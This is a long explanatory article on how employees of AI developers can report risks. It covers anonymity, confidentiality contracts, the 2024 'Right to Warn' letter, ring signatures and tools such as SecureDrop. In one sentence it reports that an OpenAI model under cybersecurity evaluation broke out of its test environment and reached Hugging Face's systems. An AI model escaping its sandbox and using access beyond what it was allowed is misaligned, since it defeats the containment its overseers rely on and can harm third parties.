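# Independent organizations as whistleblower channels for employees of AI developers

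## Whistleblowing and the position of AI companies' staff

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports danger or wrongdoing at their organization to someone able to act on it. The recipient may be a manager, a government agency, a lawyer, a charity or a newspaper, and much of what happens to the whistleblower afterwards depends on which they choose. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, published an open letter asking for a right to warn about AI's risks. They wanted the recipients to include an independent organization, meaning one that is neither the employer nor part of a government.

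Perhaps the most common definition of whistleblowing among researchers comes from Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985), according to *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review on the website of Canada's Public Sector Integrity Commissioner. It covers immoral and illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones, so a whistleblower need not have seen a crime. Some legal definitions are nearly as wide. The US law for federal employees covers gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, according to *Whistleblowing 101* by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises the US House of Representatives on dealing with whistleblowers. Most laws for private companies are narrower.

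Retaliation means any harm done to someone for reporting, including dismissal, demotion, harassment, the loss of company shares, or a lawsuit. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew thirty cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67 percent of them. The range accounts for cases with missing information. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organization, and at least 83 percent had reported externally by their last report. Because the sample came from notable cases, the retaliation figure may not apply to ordinary ones, but Beri and Baker cite an earlier study without that bias that found the same shift toward external reporting.

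### Who can receive a report

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) sorts recipients into three levels: the employer, government bodies, and everyone else. Under this scheme, a confidential talk with a small non-profit is a public disclosure, like a call to a newspaper. Lawmakers often make the same distinction, but grouping everyone else together hides large differences in what those recipients can do for the person reporting.

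| Recipient | Advise her | Hide her name | Investigate | Compel documents | Publish | Defend her in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | On company procedure | If policy provides for it | Yes | From its own staff | Seldom in its interest | No |
| Regulator | On its own procedure | Within limits | Within its field | Yes | Mainly through cases it brings | No |
| Legislator | Not on the law | Yes, within limits | If it chooses | Through committees | Yes | No |
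| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | A little | Only through a lawsuit | On her instructions | Yes |
| Non-profit | Often | By promise | As far as it has access | No | Yes | A few can |
| Journalist | No | By promise | Yes, through sources | No | Yes | No |
| The public | No | No | No | No | Already done | No |

The employer is closest to the evidence and is the only recipient that can directly stop a dangerous test. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can take a safety concern to the compliance team, openly or through an anonymous line. The team consults experts and may refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The weakness of reporting internally is that the people who receive the report may have approved the conduct.

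A regulator can overrule a company within the regulator's field. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, can subpoena testimony and records once it has issued a formal order, according to the SEC's *How Investigations Work*. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) states that the agency accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous sender who wants a financial award must act through a lawyer. According to the same document, the SEC cannot act on matters outside securities law and generally does not comment on whether it has opened an investigation, so a whistleblower may wait a long time without news. The agency is also busy, with about 25,000 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Beri and Baker.

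Members of Congress can open an inquiry, propose a law or publicize a problem. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* explains that House rules, with some exceptions, forbid offices from publicly naming a protected whistleblower without her written consent, and that offices may receive trade secrets. Congressional offices cannot give her legal advice, and her employer may still accuse her of stealing documents or sue her for defamation. No one in Congress has to take up the matter, and the Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working With Congress* warns that offices have far more work than they can handle.

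Unlike other whistleblower channels, a lawyer owes the client both confidentiality and loyalty. However, lawyers usually cannot judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

Non-profits vary the most. Protect, a British charity, advises more than three thousand people a year on their rights and on how to report safely, according to Protect's *Impact report 2024* (2025). CIRAS, a British service for transport workers, receives safety concerns, removes anything that might identify the sender, passes them to the company and reports back its answer. AI also has external evaluators, which test companies' models or investigate incidents, usually under an agreement with the company. They have technical knowledge that lawyers and most officials lack, but they have no subpoena power and can see only what the company lets them see.

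AI companies' staff have made heavy use of journalists, who can publish their concerns. In April 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, described sixteen cases from the previous twelve months in which people at AI and technology companies had gone to the press anonymously. It also described six cases of named whistleblowers, some of which had unfolded over most of a decade. One AI employee, in a survey response quoted by Wilson and colleagues, thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns but would have preferred a more structured channel if one had existed. A whistleblower who speaks to the public directly controls what she says but has no one to shield her name or check what is safe to release.

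### Anonymous and confidential reports

The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows the sender's name and promises not to reveal it. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* adds the condition that the name can be released only with the sender's consent.

CIRAS accepts confidential reports but not anonymous ones. Its *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains that nobody can ask an anonymous sender for missing details, tell her what the company answered or let her dispute that answer. Software has weakened this argument. OpenAI's anonymous line, for example, lets the compliance team exchange messages with a sender it cannot identify. But confidential reporting still has the advantage that a recipient who knows the sender's job can see which details would identify her. The charity Protect's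 *Why staying anonymous isn't as safe as it seems* notes that anonymous reporting systems often cannot show people which details could identify them.

The content of an anonymous report can reveal who sent it. Everyone who could have sent the report belongs to its anonymity set. If the reported fact came up in a meeting of only six people, the company has six suspects, and encryption will not help much. Employers can also shrink the set by searching their own records. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and compared news articles containing leaks with that material to find out which employees had access to the leaked information. Of the thirty whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails, and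 people who stay hidden rarely become famous enough to be included in such a sample.

Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. A worker who claims retaliation must show that the employer punished her because of the report. Protect points out that an employer that has quietly worked out who she is can claim it didn't know, because the report was anonymous.

Confidentiality can also fail because others may demand the whistleblower's name from whoever holds it. The SEC warns that it may have to produce documents revealing a whistleblower's identity in court or administrative proceedings. CIRAS limits this risk by destroying identifying details after closing a report.

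### What the contracts forbid

AI companies commonly use contracts to restrict what their staff can say, including non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information outside the company, but an employee bound by one may still publicly call her employer reckless if she reveals nothing confidential. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts.

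Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and giving up shares they had already earned, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop them from future contracts. But the law that allowed them did not change, LawAI notes. American courts let adults sign away most rights, and although judges sometimes refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, she cannot know in advance whether they will.

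Some staff fear that their confidentiality agreements prohibit more than leaks to the press. One employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote believed that even going to the government would have breached the agreements. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may also withhold information from outside reviewers invited by the company, for fear of breaking their contracts, unless management specifies what they may share.

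### Dangers that break no law

Most American protection for private-sector whistleblowers is designed for people who report crimes to the authorities, and the feared risks of AI often do not fit that model. LawAI explains that no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railroads and food processing, and some of these cover hazards that violate no rule, but it has not passed one for AI. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, has a strong general statute, but it covers only reports of violations. Federal employees have better protection, but private companies build most of the large general-purpose models, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes.

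Some state laws are exceptions. New York and Illinois protect reports of certain dangers to the public, and California's newer AI law covers some reports of catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than fifty deaths or injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a hypothetical to show how much whistleblower protections can leave out. A routine test reveals that a new model, once a user has talked it past its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff consider easy to circumvent, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. It is also highly uncertain whether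 the law would protect an employee who had told a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with the file-sharing service Napster, which was founded in 1999. Courts were still settling which such services were lawful in 2005.

A case close to the hypothetical occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. All three campaign for a stronger statute, but LawAI's reading of the law supports their finding.

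Bullock and Arnold argue that often only the people who helped build an AI model can identify its risks. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, never worked for Madoff but could see from the reported returns that something was wrong. An unreleased AI model gives outsiders no such evidence. Wilson and colleagues add that government agencies have few staff with the technical training to judge what an insider brings them.

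This would seem to favor an expert body outside government, but the usual objection concerns trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the problem, since a finding that a model is dangerous need not reveal how the company built it, and they know of few whistleblowers who have damaged an employer by revealing secrets. Yet they too would let whistleblowers disclose trade secrets only to lawyers and official bodies. This would exclude an independent evaluator, even when it could understand the evidence better than the agency could.

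### The monitoring example

Suppose an employee of an AI company believes her colleagues are testing an unreleased model without enough monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. The company is not clearly breaking any law. She tells a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

OpenAI lists weaknesses in monitoring among the safety concerns it wants staff to raise. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, October 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information.

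Whether the company can identify the employee depends on how many people know how the test is set up, and on how much of her information the non-profit repeats when it makes inquiries. Precise questions are harder for the company to dismiss than vague ones, but they may reveal that she was the source.

The non-profit can probably tell whether the monitoring she describes is inadequate, which a newspaper or a member of Congress might struggle to do. It cannot demand the logs, but it can ask the company, alert an official or publish. If it tests the company's models by agreement, it risks losing that access by doing any of these.

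An employee who takes a concern to a private non-profit evaluator may breach her non-disclosure agreement, and the company may be able to punish her lawfully. OpenAI's policy lets staff approach government agencies and legislators without notifying the company, but it treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct and does not list private evaluators among the outside authorities it names. Where no statute protects an employee who reports a legal but dangerous practice to a private body, her main protection is the non-profit's ability to keep her identity confidential.

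## The 2024 letter asking for a right to warn

The people who signed the June 2024 letter complained that their contracts stopped them from speaking about risks and that they had nobody suitable to speak to except the companies themselves. The contracts had become public knowledge only a few weeks earlier, through a dispute over the papers OpenAI gave to departing staff.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

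Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly forecasting AI progress, and resigned in April 2024. He explained on the forum LessWrong that he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He did not mention that he had refused to sign its exit agreement. In May, another user guessed that he had refused and proposed that donors make up some of his financial loss. Kokotajlo replied, in *simeon_c's Shortform*, that the shares he had given up probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticize the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

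On 17 May Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that, besides banning criticism for life, the agreement forbade former employees to acknowledge that it existed (quoted in Willison 2024). This explains why outsiders had heard so little. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the clause on criticism, which covered disparaging statements to "any third party" if they were reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. On its face, "any third party" includes non-profit evaluators as well as newspapers.

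Employees had a strong reason to sign the agreement because refusing could cost them their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork that he would lose his within 60 days if he did not sign. Documents that Vox published later in May showed that OpenAI gave some people seven days to decide. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, the company told him that he might be unable to take part in the share sales it organized, which would have made his equity hard to sell. Kokotajlo valued his own shares at about $1.7 million in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a figure of about $2 million.

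OpenAI backed down within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on 18 May and wrote that he had not known about the provision on equity, although Vox then found his signature on company documents that allowed it. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never canceled vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo got his equity back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also promised to drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

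OpenAI was inconsistent in releasing former employees from the agreement. Some received an email stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" it, which is weaker than a release. Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years before, did receive a release from the ban on criticism, but he hesitated to announce it because he had also promised not to reveal that the ban existed. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these accounts in *OpenAI #8*, along with Piper's view that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract. AIWI counts only five people who have publicly confirmed their release, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed the agreement.

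The release also did not free anyone to talk about what they had seen at work. Kokotajlo pointed out that he still had confidentiality obligations from the day he joined. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee whose organization METR evaluates AI models, thought these obligations held back more criticism than the non-disparagement clause did, because they covered anything a person had observed inside the company. She also described a softer pressure that came from wanting a reputation for keeping to what she signed, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

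### The four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024 with thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six, four of them current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Nanda was the only one of the five current employees to use his name, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

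The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell anyone else. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will "facilitate a verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
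3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public or with any of those same recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The second principle describes one anonymous process with three recipients joined by "and", while the third joins the recipients with "or". On the most natural reading, an employee who used the anonymous process would not have to rely on a single recipient. But the signatories did not specify whether every report would go to all three or whether the sender would choose. This matters because if the board automatically receives whatever the independent organization receives, the employer has the text and can look for clues to who wrote it.

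The third principle includes a condition about trade secrets, but the second does not. Read literally, the second principle could let employees use the anonymous process to send confidential technical details to a private organization, which is more than Wilson and colleagues would allow. The signatories may have thought that a discreet expert body needed no such condition, or they may not have examined the issue.

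The fourth principle is the most contentious, but it is narrower than it looks. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed that reached all three recipients. Until then, the signatories wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public. This gives a company a reason to build the process, because it would then hear about problems before the press does. But the principle depends on whether a process is "adequate" and whether it has "failed", and the letter defines neither term. If the independent organization takes a report seriously, asks the company about it and receives a polite assurance, it is unclear whether the process has failed, even after a month of silence. If an employee went public and had guessed wrong, the company could say its promise did not apply.

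The letter barely describes the independent organization. "Relevant expertise" seems to rule out most newspapers and most general whistleblowing charities. "Independent" must exclude an organization that the company controls, but might not exclude one that it funds. The organization would need funding from somewhere, and if each company funded its own recipient, the recipient would depend on the company it was receiving complaints about. A shared fund or a foundation grant would weaken that dependence, but would make it harder to compel any one company to cooperate. Someone would also have to decide which organization is "appropriate", and the letter does not assign that choice to the staff, the company or the state.

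It is also unclear what the organization would do with a report. It might advise the sender, check the claim, pass it to a regulator, press the company for changes or publish it. These roles can conflict, because an adviser should follow the sender's wishes, while an organization that takes public safety seriously may feel it has to act against them. Leaving this open was perhaps sensible in a proposal meant to win over several companies at once, but it means a company could claim to have met the second principle with an organization that did little more than forward reports.

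### What verifiable anonymity requires

Verifiable anonymity means that the sender can check for herself that nobody could look up who she is. She doesn't have to trust her employer or rely on a promise not to look, as she would with an ordinary hotline. The letter gives no technical definition, but a verifiably anonymous system would have to meet five requirements, and failing any one of them can undo the rest.

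An organization that takes reports online has to hide who contacts it. Encryption conceals what an employee writes to a whistleblowing site but does not by itself conceal that she visited it, and *A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) warns that a visit alone may be enough to raise suspicion. The usual remedy is Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site. The paper proposes a more thorough system called AdLeaks, in which online advertisements would carry code that makes every reader's browser send back a small, empty encrypted message. A whistleblower's browser would send an encrypted piece of her report instead. An eavesdropper could not tell the two apart, so she would look like anyone else who had seen an advertisement.

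The channel must also leave no useful records with the employer. Tor does not help much on a company laptop that logs what its user does. If an employee downloads a document to send it, the company's file system may record the download, and the file may contain her name or an invisible mark. The safest practice is to use a personal device and a network the employer does not run, but that covers only the act of sending, and the company still knows who opened which document beforehand.

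*Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025) points out that authorities can demand a journalist's call logs from the phone company and email records from the email provider. An independent organization would protect employees better by never learning their names than by making a strong promise of confidentiality, because a court could order it to disclose any name it knew.

When the sender is hidden this well, the recipient has no reason to believe that the message comes from an employee of the company. Anybody could send an independent organization an alarming story about a secret AI model, and its few experts could spend their time on hoaxes. The sender therefore needs to prove that she is an employee without revealing which one, and cryptographers have known how to do this for a quarter of a century.

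Last, the report must not give its author away through what it contains. No software can guarantee this.

The word "verifiably" calls for caution even for the technical parts. Experts can inspect a system's published code, but an employee at home cannot easily confirm that the server is running that code. A better design keeps her name on her own device, so that a dishonest operator cannot record it. She would still have to trust Tor, her computer and the people who checked the mathematics, but not her employer.

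### Signing as one of many

Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), showed how someone can prove they belong to a group without revealing who they are. Their example is a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would prove that the story came from the cabinet but would also identify him, while an anonymous message would give the journalist no reason to believe it. An older method, the group signature, lets members sign on behalf of a group, but a group manager can later identify the signer, and the prime minister may control the manager.

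Their solution was the ring signature, which uses ordinary public-key cryptography. Each person has a secret key and a matching public key that anyone may see. Anyone can use person $i$'s public key to compute a function $g_i$, but only the holder of the secret key can invert it.

Suppose an employee wants to sign a message $m$ as one of $r$ colleagues. She collects all their public keys, her own included, without asking anyone's permission. Then her computer does the following:

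1. It condenses the message into a short string $k$, which serves as the key of a standard encryption function $E_k$.
2. It picks a random starting value $v$. For every colleague $i$ other than herself it also picks a random number $x_i$ and computes $y_i = g_i(x_i)$.
3. It works out the one missing value, her own $y_s$, that makes this equation true:

$$E_k(y_r \oplus E_k(y_{r-1} \oplus E_k(\cdots \oplus E_k(y_1 \oplus v)\cdots))) = v$$

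4. It uses her secret key to run her own function backwards on $y_s$, which gives $x_s$.

The symbol $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ. The equation starts from $v$, goes through every member in turn and must return to $v$, hence the name "ring". The signature consists of all the public keys, $v$ and the numbers $x_1$ to $x_r$.

To check it, the recipient computes every $y_i$ from the corresponding $x_i$, which needs only public keys, and sees whether the equation holds. Someone without any of the secret keys has no feasible way to find numbers that satisfy it, so the message must come from a member of the ring. But the number that the signer worked out backwards looks just as random as the numbers she picked, and nothing in the signature marks the place where she closed the ring. The chance of naming the right person from the signature alone is $1/r$, and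 unlimited computing power does not improve it. (The design needs its complicated equation. Rivest and colleagues first tried simply combining the $y$ values with $\oplus$, and found that in a large enough ring an outsider could forge signatures with linear algebra.)

Even if a judge ordered an independent organization to hand over everything it had, the signature would not identify anyone. Each extra member of the ring adds only one or two multiplications, though the signature gets longer as the ring grows.

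A ring signature works only if every colleague in the ring has a public key that the recipient can connect to a real person. If the employer runs the list of keys and has added invented staff, the ring contains fewer real people than it appears to. The recipient also cannot tell whether two signatures came from the same person, so ten reports might come from ten employees or from one. The signature proves only that a claim came from someone in the ring, and that person could still be wrong.

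### How a thousand possible senders become three

At a hypothetical AI company, 1,000 employees all hold keys. One of them signs a report in the name of all 1,000 and sends it over Tor from her own computer. She reports that the company ran an unreleased model for a weekend with its monitoring switched off. Only twelve people knew this, and three of them had objected to the plan at a meeting the week before.

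| What the company considers | Possible senders | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The signature alone | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Who knew about the weekend | 12 | 8.3% |
| Who had objected | 3 | 33.3% |

Although the cryptography has worked perfectly, the company's knowledge of its own staff has shrunk the anonymity set from a thousand people to three, and no signature scheme can change that.

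The step from twelve to three is less certain than the step before it. The report's author had to know the fact (unless somebody talked), but didn't have to be one of the objectors. A colleague who kept quiet at the meeting may have been just as troubled. Suppose the company considers each of the three objectors ten times as likely to have written the report as each of the nine others. Each objector then has a 10 in 39 chance of being the author (3 × 10 + 9 × 1 = 39), or about 26 percent, which makes 77 percent for the three together. Each of the nine others has a chance of under 3 percent.

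A company could not easily justify dismissing someone on a 26 percent chance, but it could leave all three employees out of the next sensitive project, which would penalize two of them for something they had not done. It could narrow the suspects further with a record of who opened the test plan on Sunday night, or with the kind of automated comparison between leaked facts and staff access that AIWI attributes to OpenAI.

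She can widen the set again by leaving out the detail about the weekend and writing only that monitoring is sometimes inadequate, but this safer version is much less useful to anyone investigating. She could also wait until more people know. Shrinking the ring to the twelve would show the recipient that she was close to the events, but the company would learn the same thing if it ever saw the signature.

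A capable recipient can do some of this work for her. An evaluator that knew about the weekend could ask the company for monitoring records covering three months and several models, so that the request did not point to one event. A regulator could do the same and insist on an answer. Publication tends to draw attention to the event, because the most specific details are usually what make a story convincing. The example is also a reason not to send identical reports to all three of the letter's recipients. It would be better to send the board a summary that an outside body had already checked for identifying details, but that body would need to be good at judging which details identify people inside a company it does not belong to.

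### Tools already in use

SecureDrop, a free system from the non-profit Freedom of the Press Foundation, lets media organizations receive documents from anonymous sources. A source opens the Tor Browser, uploads files and receives a codename, which she can use later to read replies. The server encrypts submissions for storage, and journalists open them on a computer that never connects to a network. These measures do much to hide the source's connection and keep names out of the newsroom's records.

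SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the server can read submissions as they arrive. The Tor Browser can also leave traces on the source's device, although these will not normally show which sites she visited. The system assumes that the organization running it wants to protect its sources and will resist demands to expose them. If a company installed SecureDrop for its own staff, they would have to trust it to do this. Because SecureDrop relies heavily on Tor, an attack on Tor is also a problem for sources. In *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation discussed one that appeared to be an attempt to identify people.

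GlobaLeaks is similar but serves a wider range of users, including companies' compliance departments and activist groups. It gives the whistleblower a sixteen-digit receipt that she can use to return to her report. GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* counts a user as anonymous only if she connects through Tor and has not disclosed her name. If she uses an ordinary browser, she is only "confidential", because others may log her internet address. An organization can require Tor. The software does not remove hidden information from files by default, because that information may be part of the evidence. It also cannot protect someone who submits material that only she possessed or that she was the last to view. This is the most extreme form of the twelve employees' problem.

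The PubLeaks project in the Netherlands comes close to the letter's idea of a single process with several recipients. It used GlobaLeaks as a contact point for more than 42 media groups, according to the Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart*. A shared channel to a board, a regulator and an expert body should therefore not be technically hard to build, though getting the three to agree on who reads which reports would be harder.

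SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks give the recipient no built-in proof that the sender works where she claims to. Some newer tools get that proof from the employer's email system. Mail servers add a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages to combat spam, and *KeyForge* (2019) explains that this signature covers both the contents and the sender's identity. As an unintended result, anyone holding the message can later prove that it is genuine. In *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst*, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab describes using these signatures for Psst, a service that stores whistleblowers' evidence. The system gives the user a unique code disguised as a grocery list. She emails the list from her work address, and the system checks the signature and the code.

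Even with the disguise, the employer's mail server handles a message to an outside address and may keep it. The checking server also receives the sender's address, so the proof of employment is confidential but not anonymous unless the operator adds something that hides the address.

StealthNote is a site where members of an organization can post anonymously. The user signs in with a Google work account, and Google issues a signed token containing her name and email address. Her browser then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Google signed a token for somebody at that company and that the token is tied to this message, without revealing her name or email address. The token never leaves her device, according to Aztec's *StealthNote*. The site works only for organizations that use Google's accounts, and signing in with a work account may leave an entry in records that the employer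 can read. The host can also remove posts, according to *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*.

An independent organization could combine Tor to protect the connection, a ring signature or zero-knowledge proof to prove employment, and a receipt for follow-up questions. It would also need someone who understood AI development well enough to tell the sender which sentences in a draft would identify her.

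### Replies and criticism

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, added that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity line. That line had opened in April, before the letter, and its reports go to the company. Held's reply did not address the idea of an independent organization. Google declined to comment.

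Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, found the letter baffling. He had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI systems, and complained that the letter was about regulations and non-disclosure agreements instead. In *The Open Letter*, he urged the signatories to say what they knew right away, reasoning that they were clever people who could write books and would always find something to do. Casey Newton made a milder version of the complaint in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the New York Times was that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine, which some OpenAI staff believed used GPT-4, without approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft denied it at the time.

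Newton himself gave much of the answer. The charges lacked detail because the agreements forbade it. People outside AI companies had been discussing bias and misinformation for years. Only insiders could say whether a particular company had tested a particular model properly, and their contracts covered that information. Hammond's advice amounts to asking people to break those contracts one by one and hope for the best. Kokotajlo had just put a lot of money at risk merely to keep the right to criticize, and even he was not free to reveal confidential facts. Still, Hammond has a point about persuasion, because a letter about procedures gives the public little sense of what the procedures are for. The Bing episode shows how easily a specific claim can end as one person's word against a company's. An expert recipient with access to the records might have settled that dispute.

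Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle on more practical grounds. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but thought this principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgment, which could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage trust inside the companies, because product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers reserved the right to publish what they heard. Achiam preferred a narrower promise that covered discussions of risk without confidential material.

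Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted that trust was so fragile. She wrote that colleagues had brought her into discussions of product launches, knowing that her concerns might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience answers only part of what Achiam said, because she was describing objections raised in meetings rather than disclosures to the press. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, argued that an employee who sees her company break a voluntary safety commitment has nobody to tell but the company. Achiam's narrower promise would not help her, since the evidence of a broken commitment is usually confidential.

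Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, partly because he did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate. He still thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who had raised an alarm. For confidential material, he wanted an internal procedure backed by a regulator that could receive the information in confidence. This is the strongest alternative to the letter's independent organization, but it requires a regulator with authority over the danger in question, and in June 2024 the United States did not have one for most of what worried the signatories.

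A body that could hear confidential evidence without publishing it would also meet much of Achiam's objection. The employee would show her evidence to someone competent, who might tell her she was mistaken, rather than decide alone what the public should know.

### What companies have adopted

Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement. OpenAI changed its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared. Anthropic began removing such terms from its standard severance agreements on 1 June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. According to AIWI, Anthropic was the only company to receive full marks in the January 2026 edition of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored seven out of ten. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored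 zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

Companies have adopted only parts of the anonymous process the letter asked for. OpenAI has its integrity line, and Askell said in 2024 that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its own safety policy. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full, though Anthropic had promised to do the same. None of the commitments that AIWI records sets up a single channel to the board, regulators and an independent organization, or gives staff a way to verify their anonymity without trusting the company. Companies have not acted on the letter's request to include an independent organization.

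Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has a culture of open criticism. A written policy against retaliation is some evidence that it does, but in its review of OpenAI's policy, AIWI questions whether the protections are legally binding and whether the people who handle reports are separate enough from the company's lawyers and executives.

No company in AIWI's account has promised not to punish staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. The letter's reasoning still allows staff without an adequate process to go to the public, but the letter does not bind their employers or the courts.

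## Hotlines and ombudsmen that AI companies pay for

Reports made through AI companies' anonymous lines go to the companies themselves, although outside firms often supply the technology. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an American compliance firm, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). OpenAI and Meta both use Integrity Line, a platform from the German firm EQS.

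### From the phone call to the case file

A typical vendor offers a web form and a phone number that its own operators answer day and night. The operator asks set questions (what happened, when, who else knows) and types up the answers. The caller can withhold her name. She receives a case number and a password, which she can use later to read the company's questions and reply. The vendor sends the report to the company officer responsible for that kind of complaint, or to someone else if she has accused that officer.

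The officer decides how serious the report is and who should deal with it. Under OpenAI's 2026 policy, the company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security's lawyers. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people, and takes the findings to the appropriate manager to agree on an outcome. The whistleblower should hear something within 30 days. If the case involves retaliation or harassment, the company may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing it.

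These deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. A person who raises an AI safety concern will be told when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for finishing it. The same events could fall into either category. Suppose an employee reports that colleagues tested a model with too little monitoring. If she also reports that they knowingly broke an OpenAI policy by doing so, she is reporting misconduct and can expect an investigation. If no policy required more monitoring, her report is a safety concern and gets only the informal review.

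### What an outside operator changes

Using a vendor keeps the caller's voice and internet address from her employer. OpenAI states that it cannot obtain the metadata of an anonymous report. This is a benefit, but employees cannot verify it, so the hotline does not provide the verifiable anonymity that the 2024 letter requested.

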